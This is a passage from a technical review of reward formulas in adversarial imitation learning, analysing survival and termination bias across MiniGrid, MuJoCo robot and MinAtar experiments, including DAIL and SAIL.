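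Some tasks end only at the time limit, so they have no terminal state for the absorbing state to follow. Wang and colleagues could not use the absorbing state in a version of Lunar Lander from which they had removed every other ending. But all episodes of such a task have the same length, so the sign of the reward can't favour long or short ones. If an agent still fails, it must be for another reason.

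That fact also makes environments with a fixed number of steps an alternative to DAC. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accepts that a learned absorbing reward fixes the problem, but recommends these environments to researchers who want to compare existing algorithms. Fixing the number of steps is simpler for a benchmark, where the designer controls the rules, but it doesn't help when an ending is part of the task itself, as when a robot breaks the object it was meant to pick up.

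## Gridworlds with right and wrong ways to end

A robot that has to pick up and deliver a glass ends its episode whether it delivers the glass or breaks it. Here, survival bias stops the agent from finishing, and termination bias can teach it to break the glass. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, a 2020 workshop paper, Rohit Jena, Siddharth Agrawal and Katia Sycara tested adversarial imitation on small tasks that can end in success or failure. They recommend the log-odds reward, which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative, over the two fixed-sign formulas and the absorbing state. Agrawal's 2021 master's thesis, *Learning to Imitate, Adapt and Communicate*, presents the study again with another task and another formula.

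### The five tasks

MiniGrid is a library of puzzles in which an agent turns, steps forward and handles objects on a grid. Jena and colleagues used five of them.

| Task | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal square | None |
| DoorKey | Fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching the goal | None |
| GoToDoor | Opening the red door | Opening any of the three other doors |
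| RedBlueDoors | Opening the red door, then the blue one | Opening the blue door first |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal | Stepping into lava |

The right-hand column lists only the failures that end an episode early. An agent can also fail any of the tasks by running out of time. The demonstrations contain only successes.

The standard versions of RedBlueDoors and DistShift already include bad endings. The library's documentation, in the Farama Foundation's *Red Blue Door* and *Dist Shift*, lists opening the blue door too soon and falling into lava, respectively, among the ways an episode can end. The standard GoToDoor episode ends only when the agent performs a "done" action beside the correct door or when time runs out, according to the Farama Foundation's *Go To Door*. Jena and colleagues added wrong endings to GoToDoor by disabling that action and letting any opened door end the episode.

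### Why looping beats finishing above γ = 0.618

The 0.618 threshold assumes the positive reward and an oracle, a discriminator that recognises the expert's action in every state, so that this action earns a fixed amount R and any other earns nothing. For an agent one move short of the goal, finishing is worth R. The agent could instead make a wrong move, undo it with a right one, and carry on alternating:

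0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1−γ²)

Looping is worth more than finishing when γ/(1−γ²) > 1, or equivalently γ² + γ > 1. This holds when γ is above (√5−1)/2, about 0.618, whatever the length of the path. At γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

A time limit does not fix the problem with the positive reward. An agent that makes one detour and then finishes collects γR + γ²R, which exceeds R once γ passes the same threshold. In the three-state example, the threshold was higher, about 0.73, because the last move earned more than the one before it.

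### Rewards of +R and −R

Now let the oracle pay +R for the expert's action and −R for any other. One move short of the goal, the loop is worth

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1+γ)

which is negative for every γ, and about −0.50R at γ = 0.99. Finishing is still worth R. The paper compares finishing only with looping forever, but a single detour followed by the finish loses as well. It returns −R + γR + γ²R, or 0.97R at γ = 0.99, and stays below R for any γ less than 1.

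An agent that quits early also earns less than the expert. If it ends the episode with a wrong action on move k, it has earned the same rewards as the expert before that move, but on move k it gets −R where the expert gets +R. The expert may also earn more rewards afterward, so the agent's return is lower by at least 2γᵏ⁻¹R.

The result about loops depends on one right move undoing one wrong move. A climber who lets go of a ladder, slides down two rungs and climbs them again receives −R once and then +R twice, a discounted total of 0.97R at γ = 0.99. Repeating this cycle forever gives a return of about 33R, far more than reaching the top. So rewards of both signs don't always prevent loops with positive returns, even with an oracle.

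The oracle is also a strong assumption because a real discriminator's log-odds for the expert's own moves shrink to zero as the agent learns to make them. The conclusion still holds in the three-state example, where the log-odds reward is 0 for the first move, 0.693 for the step to the goal, and unboundedly negative for the step back, so the direct route has the higher return.

More awkwardly, the oracle would also make the negative reward look unbiased. If D is 1 for every expert action, ln D is zero along the expert's path and negative everywhere else, so the expert's return of zero is the highest possible. Termination bias arises only when the discriminator is sometimes unsure about good behaviour, as every real discriminator is. A discriminator that trains successfully ends up outputting 0.5.

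### A wrong door close by

A case with an unsure discriminator separates the three formulas better than the oracle does. Suppose the red door in GoToDoor is ten moves away and a green one is two moves away. The discriminator outputs 0.5 for expert-like moves and 0.05 for wrong ones, including opening the green door. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Positive | Negative | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
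| Opens the red door on move 10 | 6.6 | −6.6 | 0 |
| Opens the green door on move 2 | 0.7 | −3.7 | −2.9 |
| Alternates right and wrong moves for 100 steps | 23.7 | −116.6 | −92.9 |

In the first two columns, the positive reward ranks wandering about highest and the negative reward ranks the green door highest, but both are failures. Only the log-odds reward ranks the expert's behaviour highest.

The negative reward can still work if the discriminator becomes confident enough. Here, D for the green door would have to fall below about 0.0025 before the long walk to the red door gave a higher return. That is possible because no demonstration shows the expert opening a green door. With the log-odds reward, D only has to fall below 0.5.

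### Success rates

The expert was a program trained with PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm that the imitators also used. Each imitator had 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps, or roughly 10,000 state-action pairs. GAIL can learn from 200 pairs on walking robots, so a shortage of data is an unlikely reason for failure. Objects changed place and colour between episodes, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route. Jena and colleagues trained every method three times and tested each trained agent on 20 episodes.

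They also ran two controls in which the discriminator always output 0.5, so the reward was a constant +0.693 or −0.693 per step. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in success.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
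| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Constant +0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant −0.693 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |

The positive reward clearly failed. Agents trained with it ran to the time limit in all five tasks, as the looping argument predicts, and they did no better with a trained discriminator than with a constant in its place.

The constant penalty solved Empty completely, so a perfect score there is not evidence of imitation. The imitation library's documentation explains that a task with one kind of ending can reveal its goal, because an agent may only need to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. It adds that an absorbing state does not fix this and only lets every algorithm exploit it equally. Tasks with good and bad endings are harder to solve in this way. On RedBlueDoors the constant penalty never produced a success, presumably because the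 quickest way to end the episode is to go straight to the blue door. The 0.83 that the trained negative reward achieved there must therefore come from the demonstrations.

On GoToDoor, an agent that learns only to end the episode goes to the nearest door. One of the four doors is red, so it succeeds about one time in four. The paper's text gives this figure, 0.25, but its table has 0.38. If the true success rate were 0.25, a result that high over 60 test episodes would occur less than 2% of the time. Agrawal repeats both numbers without explaining the difference. On DistShift, the constant penalty reached 0.65, so only the remaining 0.20 of the trained negative reward's score could be due to imitation. The goal may have been the easiest exit to find in many episodes.

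The blogger amy12xx, in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (2022), found a similar split by training a discriminator on the agent's images, without demonstrations. An agent rewarded with ln D learned several MiniGrid tasks that had only good endings, and did better than ordinary adversarial imitation, but it failed on a task where it could also fall into lava. The constant rewards that amy12xx tried failed even on the easier tasks, so the sign of the reward is not always enough by itself.

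### How large is the lead of the log-odds reward?

The advantage over the trained negative reward is modest. On GoToDoor, 0.97 against 0.93 amounts to about two more successes in 60 test episodes. The gap is about five episodes on RedBlueDoors and seven on DistShift. Sampling error could easily account for the gaps on GoToDoor and RedBlueDoors. The gap on DistShift is a little over twice its standard error, but each score comes from only three trained agents, so one poor training run would be enough to produce it.

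The log-odds reward did at least come out ahead on all three tasks, as did D − 0.5, a second formula that Agrawal added. D − 0.5 also takes both signs but stays between −0.5 and 0.5. It scored 0.95 on GoToDoor, 0.98 on RedBlueDoors and 0.99 on DistShift. If the log-odds reward does have an advantage, it probably comes from having both signs and not from the logarithms. Episode lengths on GoToDoor also fit this explanation. Agents with the negative reward finished sooner and succeeded less often than agents with the log-odds reward, as they would if they sometimes went to a nearer, wrong door.

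The thesis leaves the sample size unclear. It reports 80 test episodes per training run where the paper reports 20, yet most of the scores are identical. One exception is the log-odds score on RedBlueDoors, which is 0.96 in the thesis and 0.91 in the paper.

### One absorbing state for every ending

The absorbing state performed worst where there were the most wrong endings. It scored 0.26 on GoToDoor, which is what an agent would get by opening doors without regard to colour. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the design of DAC, in which every ending leads to the same absorbing state, whichever door the agent opened. The discriminator can learn from that state that experts reach an ending, but not which ending they reach.

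Early in training, this could push an agent towards any exit. The expert always finishes, while an untrained agent often runs out of time, so the discriminator will learn to classify the absorbing state as expert behaviour. If D is 0.9 there, the positive reward is 2.303 per step from then on, which adds 228 to the return of the final move, whether the agent leaves by the green door or the red one.

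The agent still gets some information about how it finished, because the last real step earns its own reward. In GoToDoor that step may be opening a green door, and a discriminator can easily learn that the expert never does this. But this reward changes the return only slightly. In the example with the two doors, suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, as it would be once the agent finishes as often as the expert. With the positive reward, opening the red door then returns 69.3 and opening the green one returns 68.7. The difference is less than 1 per cent, so small errors in the critic's estimates could hide it.

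In RedBlueDoors, the doors are on opposite sides of the room, and the agent normally sees only the squares in front of it. When it opens the blue door, the red one is behind it, so the final step may look the same in a success and a failure, and only earlier steps can distinguish them. Yet the absorbing state scored 0.70 there, much better than on GoToDoor, where the last step shows the mistake. A lack of information about the ending therefore cannot fully explain the absorbing state's poor results.

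The reward formula may partly explain the result. Agrawal describes the absorbing state as a cure for the survival bias of the positive reward, which suggests that the baseline used that formula, whereas the pseudocode for DAC uses the log-odds. With the log-odds reward, an absorbing state at D = 0.5 contributes nothing, so the large sum that hides the last step disappears. The agent then loses 2.9 at the green door and nothing at the red one. If the baseline did use the positive reward, the comparison changed both the formula and the treatment of endings, so its result can't be attributed to the shared state alone.

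The baseline was also the experimenters' own on-policy version of DAC. That made the comparison with on-policy GAIL fairer, but the result is only weak evidence of how the full DAC method would perform.

Agrawal added Lunar Lander to the thesis because a lander can end its episode by landing or by crashing, and the results give some reason to suspect that a shared absorbing state handles this poorly. The absorbing-state agent averaged 156 points, no better than the plain positive reward and below the 200 that count as a successful landing. The negative reward averaged 240 and the log-odds reward 256. However, Wang and colleagues scored 271 with an absorbing state on the ordinary version of the game, also using an on-policy method and with only ten demonstrations to Agrawal's 100. A shared absorbing state can therefore work when there are two kinds of ending, and implementation details may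 explain much of the gap.

A designer who can tell the endings apart could give each its own absorbing state, or store the final observation in the absorbing state instead of zeros. Jena and colleagues tested neither method. The problem also arises in robotics. *RAPID* counts both reaching the goal and colliding as absorbing states, and describes handling them as especially difficult for a drone that has to fly fast using a camera.

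The choice of tasks also helped the log-odds reward. In all five gridworlds the expert finishes within about ten moves, so the termination bias that Kostrikov and colleagues expect from this reward early in training pushes the agent to end episodes quickly, roughly as it should. The same bias does more damage when training a walking robot, which can end its episode at any moment by falling over.

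## Reward formulas compared on walking robots and small games

In walking-robot tasks, unlike in the gridworlds, the expert's episodes are the long ones. Yawei Wang and Xiu Li tested eight reward formulas, mostly on walking robots, in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*. The log-odds reward, which had done best in MiniGrid, was among the worst. Chirra and colleagues later had a language model propose 200 new formulas, and the best one is never negative. The results of both studies depend heavily on whether staying alive earns points in the chosen tasks.

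### Eight formulas on six robots

Wang and Li tested the three standard formulas alongside D, D², √D, eᴰ and −1/D. These five additions differ in shape and sign. For example, eᴰ is always at least 1, and −1/D is at most −1. In the main experiment, they ran GAIL with PPO on six simulated robots, with five demonstrations per task and five training runs per formula. They rescaled the scores, apparently so that 1 is the expert's level and 0 is roughly that of an untrained policy.

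| Task | Early ending | Positive | Log-odds | Negative | D | eᴰ | −1/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Fall or jump | 1.101 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.106 | −0.008 | 0.017 |
| Hopper | Fall | 1.007 | −0.004 | −0.004 | 1.007 | 0.562 | 0.008 |
| Walker2d | Fall | 1.069 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 1.080 | 0.243 | 0.014 |
| BipedalWalker | Fall or finish | 0.966 | 0.324 | 0.020 | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.398 |
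| HalfCheetah | None | 1.101 | 1.105 | 1.104 | 1.099 | 1.107 | 1.085 |
| Reacher | None | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.887 | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.906 |

The table leaves out D² and √D, which scored within 0.06 of the positive reward on every task.

The second column comes from the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard library of simulated tasks. A *Hopper* episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. *Walker2D*, which has a two-legged robot, follows much the same rule. An episode of *Ant*, which has a four-legged robot, ends when the robot's torso gets too low or too high. *Half Cheetah* always runs for 1,000 steps, and *Reacher*, a robot arm, always runs for 50. Some of these pages describe later versions than Wang and Li used, but their version histories list no change to how episodes end.

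The differences between formulas correspond closely to how episodes end. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length, all eight formulas scored within 0.04 of one another. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the positive reward matched or beat the expert, and the log-odds reward scored about zero. BipedalWalker is a mixed case because its episodes end either when the robot's body touches the ground or when the robot passes the far end of the course, according to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*. The log-odds reward averaged 0.324 there but varied widely between training runs.

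Wang and Li do not report episode lengths, so it is an inference that the failed agents fell over at once. The inference is fairly safe for Hopper, because standing still for a whole episode would earn about 1,000 points and the penalty for using force is at most 0.003 per step. A score of zero therefore means the episodes were short, unless the robot spent long ones moving backwards. On each of the three robots, agents trained with the log-odds and negative rewards also scored the same to three decimal places, which suggests that they learned the same thing.

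Ant's score is harder to interpret because the penalty for using force is much larger there. A robot that stays up while moving its eight joints at random gains one point per step but loses about 1.3. An agent can therefore score around zero on Ant without falling, which may be what happened with eᴰ.

### Why a beginner does best by falling

This is the termination bias that Kostrikov and colleagues expected from the log-odds reward early in training, when nearly every step gives the agent a negative reward. If each step's reward is −R and γ is 0.99, an episode of 100 steps has a return of −63.4R, while one that ends in a fall after ten steps has a return of −9.6R. Until the agent behaves well enough to earn positive rewards, each extra step on its feet lowers its return.

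Short episodes make the penalty larger. Suppose the expert walks for 1,000 steps, and the agent copies the first ten perfectly before falling. Those ten steps make up 1 per cent of the expert's data and all of the agent's. The ideal D for them is 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 0.01, which gives a log-odds reward of −4.6 per step. The agent gets a negative reward even for steps it copied perfectly, because they make up a much larger share of its data than of the expert's.

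An agent that kept walking like the expert would escape this problem, because it would reach states it had rarely visited, where D is close to 1 and the reward is large and positive. But early in training, an agent that stays up a little longer usually wobbles or stands still, and the discriminator distinguishes that from expert behaviour as easily as it does a fall. The agent has to get through behaviour that earns less reward than falling before it learns to walk, and PPO, which improves a policy in small steps, may never do so.

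With the positive reward, the same ten steps earn only about 0.01 each, but an eleventh step still adds to the return, so the agent learns to stay up and its episodes get longer. Survival bias can't explain the whole result, however. The Hopper agent that Kostrikov and colleagues trained on a constant reward reached only about a third of the expert's score, whereas Wang and Li's agent matched the expert's score. The bias probably kept the robot upright long enough for it to learn to hop from the discriminator's reward.

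### A survival bonus can be too large

The weak results for eᴰ show that more survival bias isn't always better, even for robots that must not fall. Wang and Li suspect that eᴰ damages early learning because it gives a reward of at least 1 for transitions that are obviously not the expert's. A large guaranteed reward also makes an agent cautious, and a robot learning to walk has to risk falling.

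Suppose an agent can stand still with D = 0.1 at no risk, or try a more expert-like gait with D = 0.2 and a probability p of falling at each step. A reward of r per step gives an expected return of

r / (1 − γ(1−p))

With the positive reward, trying the gait increases the expected return as long as p is below 1.1 per cent, and with D as the reward the limit is 1.0 per cent. With eᴰ it is only 0.1 per cent, because the gait raises the reward from 1.11 to 1.22 per step while a fall loses all future reward. An agent trained on eᴰ will therefore accept about a tenth of the risk that the other two allow.

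### More demonstrations and other algorithms

Wang and Li repeated the experiment with 1, 10 and 20 demonstrations. Even with 20, the log-odds reward did not work on Ant, Hopper or Walker2d, as one would expect if the problem is the formula rather than the data.

On Reacher, the number of demonstrations did matter. With only one demonstration, the log-odds reward fell below 60 per cent of successful imitation and the negative reward to about 50 per cent. Every Reacher episode has 50 steps, so episode length can't explain these results. A single demonstration contains at most 50 state-action pairs, few enough for a discriminator to memorise. The discriminator then produces values of D that are too low, which hurts most under the log-odds and negative rewards. The positive reward also did better on Reacher with more demonstrations.

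Three other algorithms tested whether the results depend on GAIL with PPO. One replaced PPO with the off-policy algorithm TD3. The other two used PPO and TD3 with a Wasserstein discriminator, which outputs an unbounded score and learns to push the average scores of expert and agent as far apart as a limit on its steepness allows. Wang and Li ran all the tasks but published the results for BipedalWalker only:

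| Reward | Both PPO versions | Both TD3 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, D, D², √D | Good | Good |
| Log-odds | Poor | Very good |
| −1/D | Partial success | Failure |
| Negative | Failure | Failure |

The algorithms give consistent results for the positive and negative rewards but not for the log-odds reward. Wang and Li don't explain the difference. TD3 may get an agent past the beginner's stage before the agent settles on falling, but their TD3 agents also had larger networks. BipedalWalker is the only one of their walking tasks in which an episode can end well, so success there doesn't establish that TD3 would make the log-odds reward work on Ant, Hopper or Walker2d.

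The Wasserstein versions create another problem for rewards that depend on their sign. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the difference between the average expert and learner scores, so training does not determine where zero lies. If the raw score is used as the log-odds reward, the sign of the reward for an average step is therefore partly arbitrary.

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought, and termination bias much more common. That conclusion is hard to generalise from their six tasks, because survival bias does no obvious harm in any of them, except perhaps BipedalWalker, where the agent should reach the far end. They also say the positive reward's success conflicts with the DAC paper, but in that paper Kostrikov and colleagues wrote that this formula had worked well in environments that need a survival bonus. Kostrikov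 and colleagues objected to the formula because users would have to choose a new one for every kind of task, and Wang and Li's results support that objection.

### A search over 200 formulas

Chirra and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, handed the choice of formula to an automated search. They describe every formula as a function of x, the log-odds of the discriminator. The search worked as follows:

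1. Start with the three standard formulas and −x·eˣ, which Ghasemipour and colleagues had derived from another KL divergence.
2. Draw 20 random pairs of formulas. For each pair, give GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, the code and the results of both, and ask it to write a new formula that might do better.
3. Train agents with each new formula and measure how far their behaviour ends up from the demonstrations.
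4. Keep the ten best formulas, old or new, and repeat for ten generations.

Step 3 used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the agent's state-action pairs would have to move to match the expert's. The search therefore never used the game's score. It tested each candidate with 16 training runs, which together took under a minute on two graphics processors, so all 200 candidates took about three hours.

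The search used Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a ten-by-ten grid. The player earns a point for each alien it shoots, and the game ends when an alien or a bullet hits it. The best formula was

r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning, or DAIL. Its reward formula simplifies to D³/(D² + (1−D)²), because the sigmoid of the log-odds x is D and 0.5·(tanh(x) + 1) equals sigmoid(2x).

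| Log-odds x | D | DAIL | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.865 | 2.127 |

The two formulas differ most when the log-odds are low. Behaviour with log-odds of −2 receives 18 per cent of the reward for perfect imitation under the positive formula, but less than 1 per cent under DAIL. Chirra and colleagues found that most of the log-odds during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, which they associate with nearly random behaviour. In their view, the positive formula rewards this behaviour and makes the signal noisy. Agents trained with DAIL also ended up with less random policies, close to those of an agent trained on the true reward.

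### The bias that the search left in place

DAIL is never negative, so it still rewards survival. When the agent matches the expert and D is 0.5, the agent earns 0.25 per step. At γ = 0.99, an episode of 1,000 steps returns 25.0 and one of ten steps returns 2.4, the same ratio as with the positive reward. In the three-state example, the return under DAIL is 0.78 for the direct route and 1.01 for the detour. The detour's advantage is 30 per cent, compared with 37 per cent under the positive reward.

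The choice of game may have led the search to such formulas. An agent that loses quickly in Space Invaders can't visit most of the demonstrated states, so a formula with termination bias gets a poor result in step 3. Chirra and colleagues ran the search a second time on Space Invaders and once on Breakout, and they list the five best formulas from each of the three runs. Of these 15, 13 never go below zero, and the other two go no lower than about −0.03. DAIL reappeared in the Breakout run, multiplied by two.

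The paper describes DAIL as lacking theoretical guarantees because it doesn't correspond to a valid f-divergence, the family that includes the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The derivation in its own appendix suggests otherwise. There, Chirra and colleagues start from a convex function f and obtain the reward −f′(u), where u is ρ_π/ρ_E, and they drop additive constants. Written in terms of u, DAIL is

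1/((1+u)(1+u²))

This formula decreases as u rises, so its negative is the slope of a convex function. With an ideal discriminator, DAIL therefore corresponds to a divergence, though not one with a name. At u = 1, where agent and expert agree, the formula gives 0.25, which acts as a survival bonus, as ln 2 does in the positive reward.

### Results on the games

On Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20 per cent and raised the score by 12.5 per cent compared with the positive reward, which was the best of the starting formulas. DAIL also beat the positive reward on this game when Chirra and colleagues replaced PPO with another learning algorithm, A2C.

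Chirra and colleagues then tested DAIL on two games that the search had not used. In Asterix, the player collects treasure and loses by touching an enemy. In Breakout, the player breaks bricks with a ball and loses when the ball gets past the paddle. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, DAIL scored 0.66 on Asterix and 1.01 on Breakout, while the positive reward scored 0.52 and 0.85. The log-odds and negative rewards did poorly on both games. Chirra and colleagues think this is probably because both formulas give mostly negative rewards, which encourages agents to end the game early.

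These results come from a discriminator with a gradient penalty, which limits how steeply its output can change. The search used the same penalty throughout, so the formula it selected may be tuned to that penalty. Chirra and colleagues checked this by comparing the two formulas under other regularisers, the constraints that stop a discriminator from fitting its data too closely.

| Regulariser | DAIL, three games | Positive, three games | DAIL, Asterix | Positive, Asterix |
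|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

DAIL has a higher average than the positive reward under three of the five regularisers, and its best average is also higher (0.96 against 0.85). Its lead is most consistent on Breakout, where it did better under all five.

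On Asterix, the positive reward scored higher in three of five comparisons. With weight decay, which keeps the discriminator's weights small, it scored 1.44, more than twice DAIL's score in the main experiment. The choice of regulariser affected scores on this game much more than the choice between these two formulas. The search method also mattered. With the same budget of 200 evaluations, a standard evolutionary algorithm without a language model found a formula that scored 1.27 on Asterix but did worse than DAIL on most other tasks.

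### The same formulas at a fixed length

Chirra and colleagues also tested DAIL on five of the robots that Wang and Li used, but fixed every episode at 1,000 steps. In their tests, a Hopper that falls stays on the ground until the last step, so neither survival bias nor termination bias can affect the result.

Under these conditions, the log-odds reward did slightly better than the positive reward, but in Wang and Li's study the log-odds reward scored about zero on three of the same robots. The two groups used different simulators and code, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is what one would expect if early endings caused the near-zero scores.

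The paper's tests of three other formulas provide cleaner evidence because the same researchers ran them on both kinds of task. They derived the formulas from the squared Hellinger, Pearson and total variation divergences. Each formula gives a positive reward for a pair the expert visits more often than the agent does, a negative reward for one the expert visits less often, and zero when both visit it equally often.

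| Task | Episode length | DAIL | Squared Hellinger | Pearson | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Varies | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Breakout | Varies | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ant | Fixed | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | Fixed | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| Reacher | Fixed | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
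| Walker2d | Fixed | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

All three formulas score about zero on both games and mostly do well on the robots. The squared Hellinger formula, √(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1, averages 1.02 across the five robots, against 1.00 for DAIL. DAIL scores higher on three robots, but it scores so much lower on Reacher that it loses its lead in the average. So once episode length is fixed, a formula from a textbook divergence does about as well as the one found by search.

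DAIL still compares well with the standard formulas on the robots. Its mean score is significantly higher than theirs, and the estimated probability that it beats any given one of them on a randomly chosen robot is above one half. But its median is slightly below the log-odds reward's, and its mean includes Hopper, where it scored 65 per cent above the expert. An agent that outperforms the expert by that much isn't copying it closely, so a higher score there is poor evidence of better imitation. The Wasserstein distance that guided the search would have been a more suitable measure for the robots too.

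### Better signal or survival bias?

In the games, DAIL often scores higher than the positive reward. The sign can't be the reason, because neither formula goes below zero. On Space Invaders, Chirra and colleagues also compared DAIL with each of its two factors used alone, sigmoid(x) and 0.5·(tanh(x) + 1). All three formulas lie between 0 and 1. DAIL did best and sigmoid(x) worst, which supports their view that the shape of the formula matters.

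But the shape also determines how much reward an agent gets for surviving while behaving poorly. At log-odds of −1.8, the reward per step is 0.142 for sigmoid(x), 0.027 for the other factor and 0.004 for DAIL. A formula that gives less reward for poor behaviour both provides a clearer signal and reduces the incentive to prolong a poor episode, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how much of any score on these games reflects imitation, especially in Breakout. An agent that only keeps the ball in play will still break bricks there, and three new rows appear whenever it clears the old ones. Asterix requires more, since a player who only avoids enemies collects treasure only by accident. Because episode endings can make an evaluation misleading in this way, the imitation library by default does not train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length.

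Chirra and colleagues fixed the episode length for the robots because they knew of this problem. They didn't do the same for the games because it made performance significantly worse. The agents may have been relying on the information in the endings, or the extra steps after a lost game may have filled the data with useless states.

Training an agent on a constant reward of 0.25 per step would show how many points survival alone can earn in each game, as the constant rewards did for Hopper and MiniGrid. Another useful test would be to subtract 0.25 from DAIL's reward. The shifted formula corresponds to the same divergence and is equivalent on robots with fixed episodes, but it gives zero reward when the agent matches the expert and a negative reward to a beginner. If it failed on Asterix and Breakout, the survival bonus would account for much of DAIL's success there. Earlier papers tested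 a similar pair of formulas that differ only by a constant, with D doing well on Wang and Li's walking robots and D − 0.5 doing well in Agrawal's gridworlds.

MinAtar also includes a game, Freeway, that avoids the problem. The player earns a point for each road crossing, and being hit by a car only sends the player back to the start. Every game lasts 2,500 frames, so a reward formula can't raise the score by encouraging the agent to survive.

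## Weighting the reward by closeness to the demonstrations

Every reward formula so far uses the discriminator's output without adjusting for how reliable it is. Where the discriminator has seen little data, it may give a high D to behaviour unlike anything the expert did. Wang and colleagues proposed support-weighted adversarial imitation learning (SAIL) in 2020 to remedy both unstable training and survival bias. SAIL multiplies the adversarial reward by a separate score for closeness to the demonstrations.

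### Scoring closeness with a random network

The score comes from *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019), an earlier method by the same four researchers. They wanted a reward that depended only on the demonstrations, with no discriminator to train against the agent. Ideally, the reward would be 1 for every state-action pair that the expert might visit and 0 for every other pair. Statisticians call the first set of pairs the support of the expert's policy.

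Random expert distillation (RED) estimates the support as follows:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and never train it. This target network turns each state-action pair into a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. Train another network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers on the expert's pairs.
3. For any new pair, measure the squared distance L between the two networks' outputs.
4. Convert the distance into a score, w(s,a) = exp(−σL(s,a)).

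L is small near the demonstrations, where the predictor was trained, and usually larger elsewhere, so the score falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as behaviour gets less familiar. The constant σ controls how fast it falls, and Wang and colleagues choose it so that most expert pairs score close to 1. If L is 0.001 for a typical expert pair and 0.1 for an unfamiliar one, σ = 50 gives scores of 0.95 and 0.007. With σ = 1 both pairs score above 0.9, and with σ = 5,000 even the expert pair scores only 0.007. Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2025) point out in *Noise-Guided Transport* that Wang and colleagues set σ by hand for each task, at values from 250 to 250,000.

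A small L does not prove that a pair is close to the data, since the predictor can match the target by chance. The target outputs many numbers to make a chance match less likely. A powerful enough predictor might also learn to copy the target everywhere, which would give every pair a score of 1, but Wang and colleagues found that this did not happen with ordinary training.

With four complete demonstrations, RED scored 3,553 on the four-legged Ant and GAIL scored 3,187, but RED needed behavioural cloning to initialise its policy and GAIL did not. On a driving task with a single human demonstration, RED covered an average distance of 4,825 out of 7,485, while GAIL covered 795. The closeness score may not explain the whole gap, because RED's agent was also penalised on this task for ending an episode far from the expert's support, for example in a crash. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation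 Learning* (2021), an independent comparison that used a different physics simulator and five training runs per method, found no consistent ranking between RED and GAIL.

RED did much worse when Wang and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations. It scored 1,057 on the one-legged Hopper, 1,006 on Ant and about zero on HalfCheetah. These look like the scores of robots standing still for 1,000 steps, since Hopper and Ant give a reward for staying up and HalfCheetah doesn't. RED's reward is never negative, so it has a survival bias too.

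An agent may start too far from the expert to learn anything from the score. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, note that the reward is then close to zero wherever the agent goes, which slows or stops learning. Even a score that recognises unfamiliar behaviour can be hard to learn from. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and have to avoid unfamiliar actions. They found that the random network could tell such actions apart, but that its usual design made the error too hard for the agent to reduce. Combining states and actions differently inside the network solved the problem for them, though Blondé and colleagues saw no benefit from this in imitation learning.

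### Multiplying the two signals

SAIL keeps the closeness score but relies on the discriminator to guide the agent. In the SAIL paper, D is the probability that a pair came from the agent, so the paper's reward of 1−D is simply D in the convention used here. After conversion, the two versions of the method are:

Bounded SAIL: r = w · D

Unbounded SAIL: r = w · (−ln(1−D))

Wang and colleagues prefer the bounded version because w and D both lie between 0 and 1 and so have equal influence. The algorithm computes w once, before the agent starts to practise, but the discriminator keeps changing. In the 2020 doctoral thesis *Towards human-centered artificial intelligence*, Wang describes the combination as a "soft consistency constraint" between the two signals.

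Suppose the agent enters a region that neither it nor the expert has visited. The discriminator has no data there and happens to output 0.9 for a state-action pair. The table compares this pair with one that the expert demonstrated and the agent already copies well.

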